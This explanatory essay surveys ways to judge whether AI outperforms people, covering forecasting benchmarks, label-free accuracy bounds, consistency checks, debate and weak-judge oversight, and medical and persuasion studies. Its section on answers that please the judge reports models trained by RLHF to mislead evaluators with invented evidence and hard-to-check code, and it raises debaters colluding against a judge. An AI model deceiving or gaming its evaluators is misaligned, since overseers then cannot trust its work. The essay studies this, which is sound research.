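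The institute acknowledges that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newest models answered. It adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The margins of error also overlap so much that the results suggest equality more than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

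Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) puts superforecasters at about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI at 0.059. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, the company objects that some "market questions", such as whether July would be the warmest on record, can be answered with little more than a database. Superforecasters quoted in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

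A more damaging objection, for people and machines alike, is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already reflects what many traders believe. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat that price, so a program that copied it would have done better than most of them. Matching superforecasters on these questions may show only that a system leaves a good estimate alone when it should.

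We can reasonably conclude that AI now forecasts short-term events about as well as the best people, but not that it has overtaken them. The gap is small enough that luck can affect which one scores better. If two forecasters' average scores differ by 0.005, and the difference on a single question typically varies by 0.1, it takes about 1,600 independent questions to tell them apart. Collecting that many answers is manageable for questions about next week, but answers to questions about 2050 would come too late to use.

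### When there is no cheap check

Waiting doesn't help much with decisions that people can make only once. If a government adopts an AI system's economic plan and unemployment falls, it might have fallen further under the finance ministry's plan. The AI system and the ministry could each forecast the results of both plans, but nobody could score the forecasts for the rejected one. Randomised trials can compare some policies, such as ways of teaching reading, because thousands of schools can take part, but they can't compare two responses to a war.

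Strategy has this problem too, and luck can also make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. A reviewer can check the figures in a company's ten-year plan, and the company can compare the plan's sales forecasts with actual sales after a year. But the most important part of the plan may be a judgment about which risks are worth taking, and a reviewer who could reliably assess that judgment would have little need for the plan.

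On questions of taste, people disagree even about what a correct answer would be. Readers can vote on which of two novels they prefer, but the vote measures only what they like now. A system with better literary judgment than any editor might choose a book that readers dislike for twenty years and then come to admire, and until then its choice would look like a mistake.

Developers can also train AI most easily on tasks whose answers a program can check. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. If so, AI may well surpass people first in mathematics and programming, and its success there will be a poor guide to its judgment in politics or art. People might also fail to recognize a system that had become a better strategist than any person, because no program could check its strategies the way a kernel checks a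 proof.

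## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Many questions have no program to check the answers, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether a review is favourable. Benchmark makers usually ask several people and use the majority's answer as the key. This works while the system is less accurate than the people, but a more accurate system loses points whenever it is right and the majority is wrong.

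Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines researchers in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. For decades, better programs would have got better grades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and a decade later their grades would have been meaningless. Chess programs could still prove their strength by winning games, but a program that reads medical scans has no opponent. If it finds a cancer that no radiologist can see, the finding is scored as a false alarm because the answer key relies on radiologists' judgment. Someone could check a year later whether the patient fell ill, though Manheim thinks such a check is unlikely. If doctors reject a better treatment as a mistake, no patient receives it, so there is no result to check.

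Suppose an answer key to 10,000 yes-or-no questions is right 97% of the time, an AI system is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 488 questions, and the system is right on 294 of those. Graded against the key, the system scores 95.1%, while the people who wrote the key would score 100%. If a benchmark included only the questions this system "failed", its key would be wrong on about 60% of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this effect in image benchmarks, where selecting pictures that models get wrong also selects for wrong labels.

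Wrong labels can also affect which system ranks first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the best systems for identifying a word's meaning in a sentence now score within a point of each other, while a few percent of the labels are wrong.

One remedy is to have experts re-examine each apparent error, as *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) did for physics benchmarks. It separated models' real mistakes from right answers that the marking software had rejected and from faulty questions or solutions, and found leading benchmarks close to saturation. But this requires experts who can still tell which answer is right.

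### What agreement between people reveals

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to compare a model with people without knowing any of the right answers. Two people who are both right must agree. If each is right 90% of the time, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be, both are right at least 81% of the time. Their rate of agreement is therefore at least the square of their accuracy, which gives a limit:

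average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people).

If people agree with each other 81% of the time, they are right at most 90% of the time on average. They may be right less often, because people who make the same mistake also agree.

For the model, the limit runs the other way:

model accuracy ≥ agreement between the model and the majority label.

A model that agrees with the majority 93% of the time is thus right at least 93% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the average person. Xu and colleagues show that a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people agree (81% in this example), although researchers have often assumed that it cannot.

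The square root can be too low when there are few annotators (the people who label the items) and some are much better than others. If one is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree 50% of the time. The square root of that is 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%. A stricter version also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%, and this raises the limit to 87%. When different annotators agree 81% of the time, the strict limit is 92.1% for five annotators and 93.5% for three. The model with 93% agreement would exceed the strict limit for five annotators but not for three.

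Both rates of agreement are measured on a sample, so either could be wrong by chance. The chance that a rate measured on N items is too high by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²), and the same bound applies to the chance that it is too low by t or more. In the example, suppose the people's measured agreement is 2 points too low and the model's is 1.9 points too high. The human limit rises to √0.83, or 91.1%, and the model's minimum falls to 91.1%, so the model's lead just disappears. With 5,000 items, the chances of errors this large are at most 1.8% and 2.7%, which leaves at least 95% confidence that the model is better. With 1,000 items, they are at most 45% and 49%, which guarantees only about 6% confidence.

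Xu and colleagues applied the test to published results on three language tasks.

| Task | Average person, at most | Strict limit | Best model's agreement with the key | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| Say whether a sentence is positive or negative | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
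| Rate a sentence on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | None |

The confidence figures use the looser limit. With the strict limit, the same formula gives only about 70% for the first task. The looser limit is reasonable here because the annotators came from a large pool, where an annotator's agreement with themselves would hardly affect the average. But the models dated from 2020 or earlier and were far weaker than today's, so this crossing was very narrow.

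### How a shared mistake defeats the test

The limit on human accuracy assumes that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This assumption is plausible because some items are easier than others, but it can fail with specialists. If one annotator knows only birds and another only plants, each is right mainly where the other is guessing, so they agree less often than their accuracy would suggest.

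The limit on the model requires a different assumption, that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the majority's mistake. Even random guessing satisfies this. But most models learn from labels that people wrote, so they can learn to repeat people's mistakes.

Suppose that 80 of 100 reviews are straightforward and everyone reads them correctly. The other 20 are sarcastic, and 60% of readers take them literally. People are right 88% of the time on average and agree with each other 90.4% of the time, so the limit on their accuracy is 95.1%. With a large enough panel, the majority label is wrong on all 20 sarcastic reviews. A model that has learned to take sarcasm literally agrees with the majority every time and passes the test with 100%, but its true accuracy is 80%, below the average reader's 88%.

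A perfect model also fails the test here. It agrees with the majority on only the 80 straightforward reviews, so it scores 80%, far short of 95.1%. In general, a perfect model agrees with the majority exactly as often as the majority is right, so it can pass only if the majority's accuracy is higher than the limit on the average person's accuracy.

Accuracy is easy to estimate without an answer key when people make mistakes independently. If five people are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority answer is right 99.1% of the time. When many people make the same mistake, a larger panel only makes a wrong majority more likely.

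Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on 100 generated images, asking ten people which colour or shape appeared most often. People were right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes, and both assumptions held. But the models had trained on generated images whose contents were known, so they had no human mistakes to copy. The researchers advise anyone who uses the test to collect a few true answers, for example from biopsies. The most useful cases would be those where the majority was wrong, because the assumption about the model applies only to those cases.

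Disagreement among experts can also make a weak model look like an expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. It scored both on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed findings and false alarms. When the five agreed on whether a medical device was visible, the three scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. When the five split three to two, the three scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. An overall score mixes these cases and hides the models' weakness on the clear ones, so the paper recommends reporting results separately by level of agreement. On the disputed X-rays, the scores can't show whether the models saw something the radiologists missed or were only guessing.

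Even when both of its assumptions hold, Xu and colleagues' test compares a model only with the average annotator. If five annotators average 90% accuracy, one of them may be right 99% of the time. A model with 93% accuracy would be better than the group's average but much worse than its best member. A hospital that could send every scan to that person would get less accurate readings if it used the model instead.

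### Contradictions that prove a mistake

Sometimes two answers can't both be right, and a person can see this without knowing which is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such contradictions to look for errors in systems whose answers people cannot mark directly. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that beats grandmasters after giving up a piece. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and some changes to a position should leave its rating the same.

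| Change that should make no difference | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

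Large contradictions were rare but serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions still left between a seventh and a third of the failures. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling.

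The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. The table gives the share of cases in which the contradiction exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall over time, and record race times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
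| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row exaggerates how much harder that rule is. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of only 0.04 was enough to reach the threshold. The other rows don't have this problem, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on all of them.

To test bail decisions, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions in which the record was better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the record was worse. Lawyers might disagree about whether any one of these suspects should get bail, but the two decisions can't both be right.

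Newer models still contradict themselves, but how often depends on the test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten rules. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the first rule in the table more than half the time under a stricter threshold, which counted 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite as a failure. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

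### Consistent and wrong

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances were 40% and 30%, this change would replace a correct first forecast with a wrong one.

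The absence of contradictions proves even less. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the first two rules in the forecasting table without knowing anything. More rules would catch this forecaster, but no number of them can establish accuracy. Andrews (2026) explains why in *Revealed Rationality*, using a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Someone who gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on each that returns a dollar. They would then lose at least 20 cents whoever wins. De Finetti proved that forecasts avoid such guaranteed losses if and only if they fit some possible assignment of probabilities, but that assignment can be far from reality.

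When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts, it removed every contradiction they measured, but its Brier score, which compares forecasts with what happened, got 4% worse. A smaller model that they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast left some contradictions but improved the score by 9.3%.

Among existing models, consistency can still be a clue to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters who followed a rule about conditional probabilities more closely also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of up to 0.92. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation ranged from 0.67 to −0.36, depending on the questions and the measure. Part of the link exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to obey particular rules did not reliably improve its accuracy, so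 the clue would lose its value if developers trained models to pass the checks.

Counting contradictions is also a poor way to rank machines against people. Leela contradicts itself and still beats every grandmaster, and Fluri and colleagues did not test how often people break the same rules. Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in choosing how to divide a budget. But the same generation of model broke the simplest rule of forecasting more than half the time.

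## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger performers

Checks for agreement and contradiction use only the answers. A judge who also reads the reasoning may recognise good work that they could not have produced. Researchers have tested these weaker judges, human or AI, mostly on tasks with known answers, so that they can score both the judge and the performer.

### People who did not notice that others were better

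In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated their scores. In the grammar study, students from the top and bottom quarters later graded five other students' tests and then rated themselves again. The low scorers graded less accurately, and seeing better work than their own did not lower their opinion of themselves. The high scorers raised their opinion of themselves, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else had done as well as they had.

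Recognising good grammar takes much the same knowledge as using it. Someone who thinks "between you and I" is correct will mark down a person who writes "between you and me", mistaking that person's better knowledge for an error.

Fortune (2023) describes a statistical problem with the best-known part of the study. People in the bottom quarter thought they had beaten 62% of the others, and people in the top quarter thought they had beaten 68%. On average, the bottom quarter actually beat 12.5% and the top quarter 87.5%. If everyone guessed 65% regardless of skill, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by more than 20. The pattern could therefore appear even if low scorers were not especially unaware of their ability. The objection matters less for the grading exercise, which tested how well students judged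 other people's work.

### Ranking chess champions with a weaker program

Chess provides a more encouraging case. In 2006, the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the program Crafty to rank fourteen world champions, many of whom had higher ratings than the program. For each position in a set of championship games, Crafty scored the champion's move and its own choice of move. The difference between the two scores counted as the champion's error. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, ranked first because he had the lowest average error.

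Many readers objected that Crafty, whose rating was at most 2620, was too weak to judge such players. If so, weakening it further should have scrambled the ranking. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) therefore repeated the analysis with Crafty looking 2 to 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Capablanca stayed first and Wilhelm Steinitz last at every depth.

Guid and Bratko report in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that stronger programs also produced mostly similar rankings. Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of its time, differed from Crafty on some close comparisons. Crafty had ranked Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov, but Rybka 3 reversed their order. Bobby Fischer also did significantly better when Rybka 3 was the judge.

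The programs disagreed much more about single positions. Guid and Bratko gave a position from a 1914 game to ten programs, some of which were different versions of the same program. Five preferred one side, four the other, and one rated the position as level.

A judge can be unreliable on single moves and still rank players well, because random errors cancel out over many moves. Suppose one champion really loses 0.10 pawns per move on average and another loses 0.13, and the judge's measurement of each move has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 pawns. The judge would favour the better player only about 53% of the time if it compared one typical move by each, but about 99% of the time if it compared their averages over 1,000 moves each.

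Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one player. If the judge undervalues a player's style, more games make it more likely to rank that player too low. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that players who avoid complicated positions tend to score better by this method, and argues that Crafty's ability to rank stronger players is counterintuitive and needs justification. Guid and Bratko agree that Capablanca's result partly reflects a preference for simple positions.

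The method also can't show that a champion is better than the judge. Crafty's own moves would get a perfect score, because they always match the moves it chooses. The method would therefore rank Crafty above every champion, including those who would beat it. This kind of judge can still compare two performers who are both better than it is.

AI models that judge other models' answers show a similar pattern. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compared the AI judges' verdicts with people's votes. Even the judge that agreed least with people on single comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.87 with the human one. But the judges' estimates of the gaps between models were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points. A 63-point lead means an expected score of 59%, so an error of that size can make equally good models look clearly different or hide a real lead.

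### When judges see no difference

Judges who cannot tell two performances apart may conclude that they are equally good. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for the machine's translations and for human ones.

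This definition makes parity easier to reach when the judging is poor. Suppose people score translations out of 100, human translations are really 2 points better than the machine's on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 25. With 500 scores for each side, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a measured gap of 2 points would not be significant and the machine would reach parity. With 5,000 scores for each side, the standard error is 0.5 points and the same gap is clearly significant. Careless judges add noise to the scores, which raises the standard error just as a smaller sample does.

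In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare human and machine translations, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents. A machine might, for example, translate a company's name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the third, a mistake that only someone who read both would see.

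The earlier test had therefore missed a human advantage, and a similar test could just as easily miss a machine's. If a system's translation of a poem contained allusions that only a few scholars would recognise, ordinary judges might rate it as equal to a plainer human version.

### Answers that please the judge

Developers often train AI models to produce answers that people approve of, whereas the chess champions did not choose their moves to get good ratings from Crafty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model can improve its ratings by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate.

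Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program that evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to test. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with ratings of similar arguments and another with general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

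| Task | Rise in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

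The models' accuracy barely changed. After the first kind of training, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings didn't see the stories at all. Training could therefore reward the model only for sounding right.

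Their full account on ICLR Blogposts describes a rerun of the reading experiment with general preferences, using complete stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. With the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its predicted ratings rose. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

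The original study is therefore weak evidence that normal training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about the judges, because the evaluators had the full stories and the model's arguments still fooled them, whatever the flaws in its training. An evaluator with three minutes and about 5,000 tokens of text (several thousand words) can do worse than chance against a model that argues well for wrong answers.

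*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were less successful at arguing for a falsehood when a person was already confident of the truth. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive whether they argued for true or false claims. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong. Only about 12% of all initial answers were both confident and correct, so this protection against being misled rarely applied. It would apply even less often to questions that no human could answer.

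### Two advocates and a judge

A judge can also get help from an AI model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable model before they answered difficult questions. The people who had this help did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help, so they must have rejected at least some of the model's mistakes.

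In a debate, a method related to interactive proofs, two models argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this method with questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Over three rounds, the debaters could quote the story to the judge, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judge then chose between the two answers.

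| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer, right or wrong | 54% | 78% |
| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 76% | 88% |

AI judges who could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, so debate gave judges who couldn't read it most of the benefit of doing so. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, but making a single advocate more persuasive made them less accurate. Persuasive skill seems to help the judge as long as someone equally skilled argues the other side.

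These debaters had more information than the judge but were not necessarily more intelligent. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story, but a difficult piece of reasoning may have no equivalent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore covers nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with judges mostly weaker than the debaters. Judges did better with a debate than with a single advocate on every kind of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also worked better than no help, but giving the judge the article worked best.

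When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without one. But debate did help when an advocate could choose which answer to defend. Judges found a lone advocate equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the advocate faced an opponent, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones.

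Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the result depends on each side's general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

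The researchers then extrapolated these trends to a system 400 rating points ahead of the original judge. They allowed for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picked sides at random. This estimate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. Two very capable systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which would make the true figure lower.

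### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on problems where the judge saw all the information. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. In the debate version, another copy of that model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions.

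| Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Problems | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Programming | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | +14.0 points |
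| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | +15.7 points |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but a critic made it a much better judge of solutions. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain where debate worked, since the first two pairs had almost the same gap and very different results. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Neither was true in the two pairs where the critic didn't help. The judges in those pairs checked solutions much less often after a critic gave its view, and treated that view as evidence in itself. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

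Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Critics helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions, for example by giving an input on which a program failed. The judge could check this without knowing how to write the program. A critic of an economic plan might not be able to offer anything so easy to check. The researchers also needed known answers to find out whether a critic was better than the judge, so without an answer key nobody could be sure that a debate was helping.

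### A weak teacher and a strong student

A weaker judge's verdicts can also be used as training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models generally became more accurate than the models that supplied the labels. When the training also reinforced the strong model's own confident answers, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

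The student can do better than its teacher because it has already learned a great deal, and the labels mostly show it which task to perform. Random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out, as Crafty's did, but the student may learn to repeat consistent ones.

The researchers needed an answer key to see that the students had improved, because grading against the teachers' labels would have penalised students for avoiding their teachers' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a possible way to measure improvement without an answer key. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a student is better than its teacher by at least the amount that the two disagree. But if the assumptions fail, the disagreement may come from the student's own mistakes, and the judge would be unable to tell. According to the paper, too much training can also make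 a student copy its teacher's errors.

### Comparing how models reach the same answer

A judge may also be able to detect ability in how a model works, even when every model gets the right answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a saturated benchmark can still be used to compare models in this way. For each half-year, the researchers chose tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. An AI judge read two transcripts (records of how the models worked), both ending in a correct answer, and decided which came from the more capable model.

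The researchers calibrated the judge using comparisons between older models of known ability, then predicted how newer models would do on harder tasks whose results the judge had not seen. For 16 models released from mid-2025 to mid-2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one. Taking square roots, the typical error was about 0.5 units of ability instead of 1.2. When the judge scored each transcript on its own, the squared error was 1.01, so comparing two pieces of work was much more informative than rating one.

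The predictions did not get worse as new models moved further beyond the best of the older ones. This suggests that a judge calibrated on weaker systems can recognise at least some progress beyond them. But the improvement over the simple baseline was statistically clear only for programming and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, the method did not beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested.

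The largest failure came in early 2025, with the study's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Judges from late 2024 underrated five of these models in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, one of the first well-known reasoning models. The same judges were fairly accurate about three non-reasoning models from the same period.

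Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error, so the unfamiliar text was only part of the problem. The relationship between how a model worked and how capable it was had also changed. A judge may therefore be able to track steady progress well beyond the range it was calibrated on, but badly underrate a system that becomes more capable by working in a new way.

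## Performance at work: professionals, research and the economy

A judge who misunderstands how a system works may still be able to see whether its work succeeds, for example by whether a donor gives money or a client accepts a drawing. Jobs also require far more abilities than chess or mathematics do, so outperforming professionals in most jobs would be much stronger evidence that a system had surpassed people in general.

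### Doctors and debaters

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians who could use reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

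The physicians' score depends on what they are allowed to use. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that, in an earlier test, the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 physicians in that test scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Physicians with reference materials scored 16 points higher on this kind of case, though differences between the two tests may account for part of that. The remaining gap is very large. But a generalist would normally call a specialist about such a case, so the study doesn't show that the system is better than the best doctor in each field.

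A simulated case also leaves out much of a doctor's work. In the 2025 test, a second AI model supplied information from the case file on request. A patient simulated this way never misunderstands a question or hides how much they drink. The doctor doesn't have to notice that the patient looks ill, feel a swollen abdomen, or persuade them to accept treatment.

The journal's cases also all end in a diagnosis, so they can't show how often a system would flag a disease in someone who doesn't have it. Suppose a rare disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a system flags 83% of the patients who have it and 2% of those who don't. About 24 of every 25 patients it flags will not have the disease.

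Persuasion is easier to test realistically, because the people being persuaded can take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further the AI moved it.

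| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second attempt, 43 of them could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

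When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, and word for word it argued about as well as they did. The unrestricted result is the relevant one for predicting who would win an argument by text message, since a campaign manager has no reason to slow the AI down, but the restricted result is more relevant to whether AI has a deeper understanding of what moves people.

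Winning these arguments is also weak evidence of good judgment. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, but in the experiment they could only communicate in writing. The experiment shows that AI beats them at written fundraising, but not whether it would do better in person.

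### Work that clients pay for

Two benchmarks cover many occupations, and their results differ sharply. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), which draws its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. According to Epoch AI, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and an expert compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025, The Decoder reported that experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in nearly half of the tasks. In later results, the best model reached about 74%.

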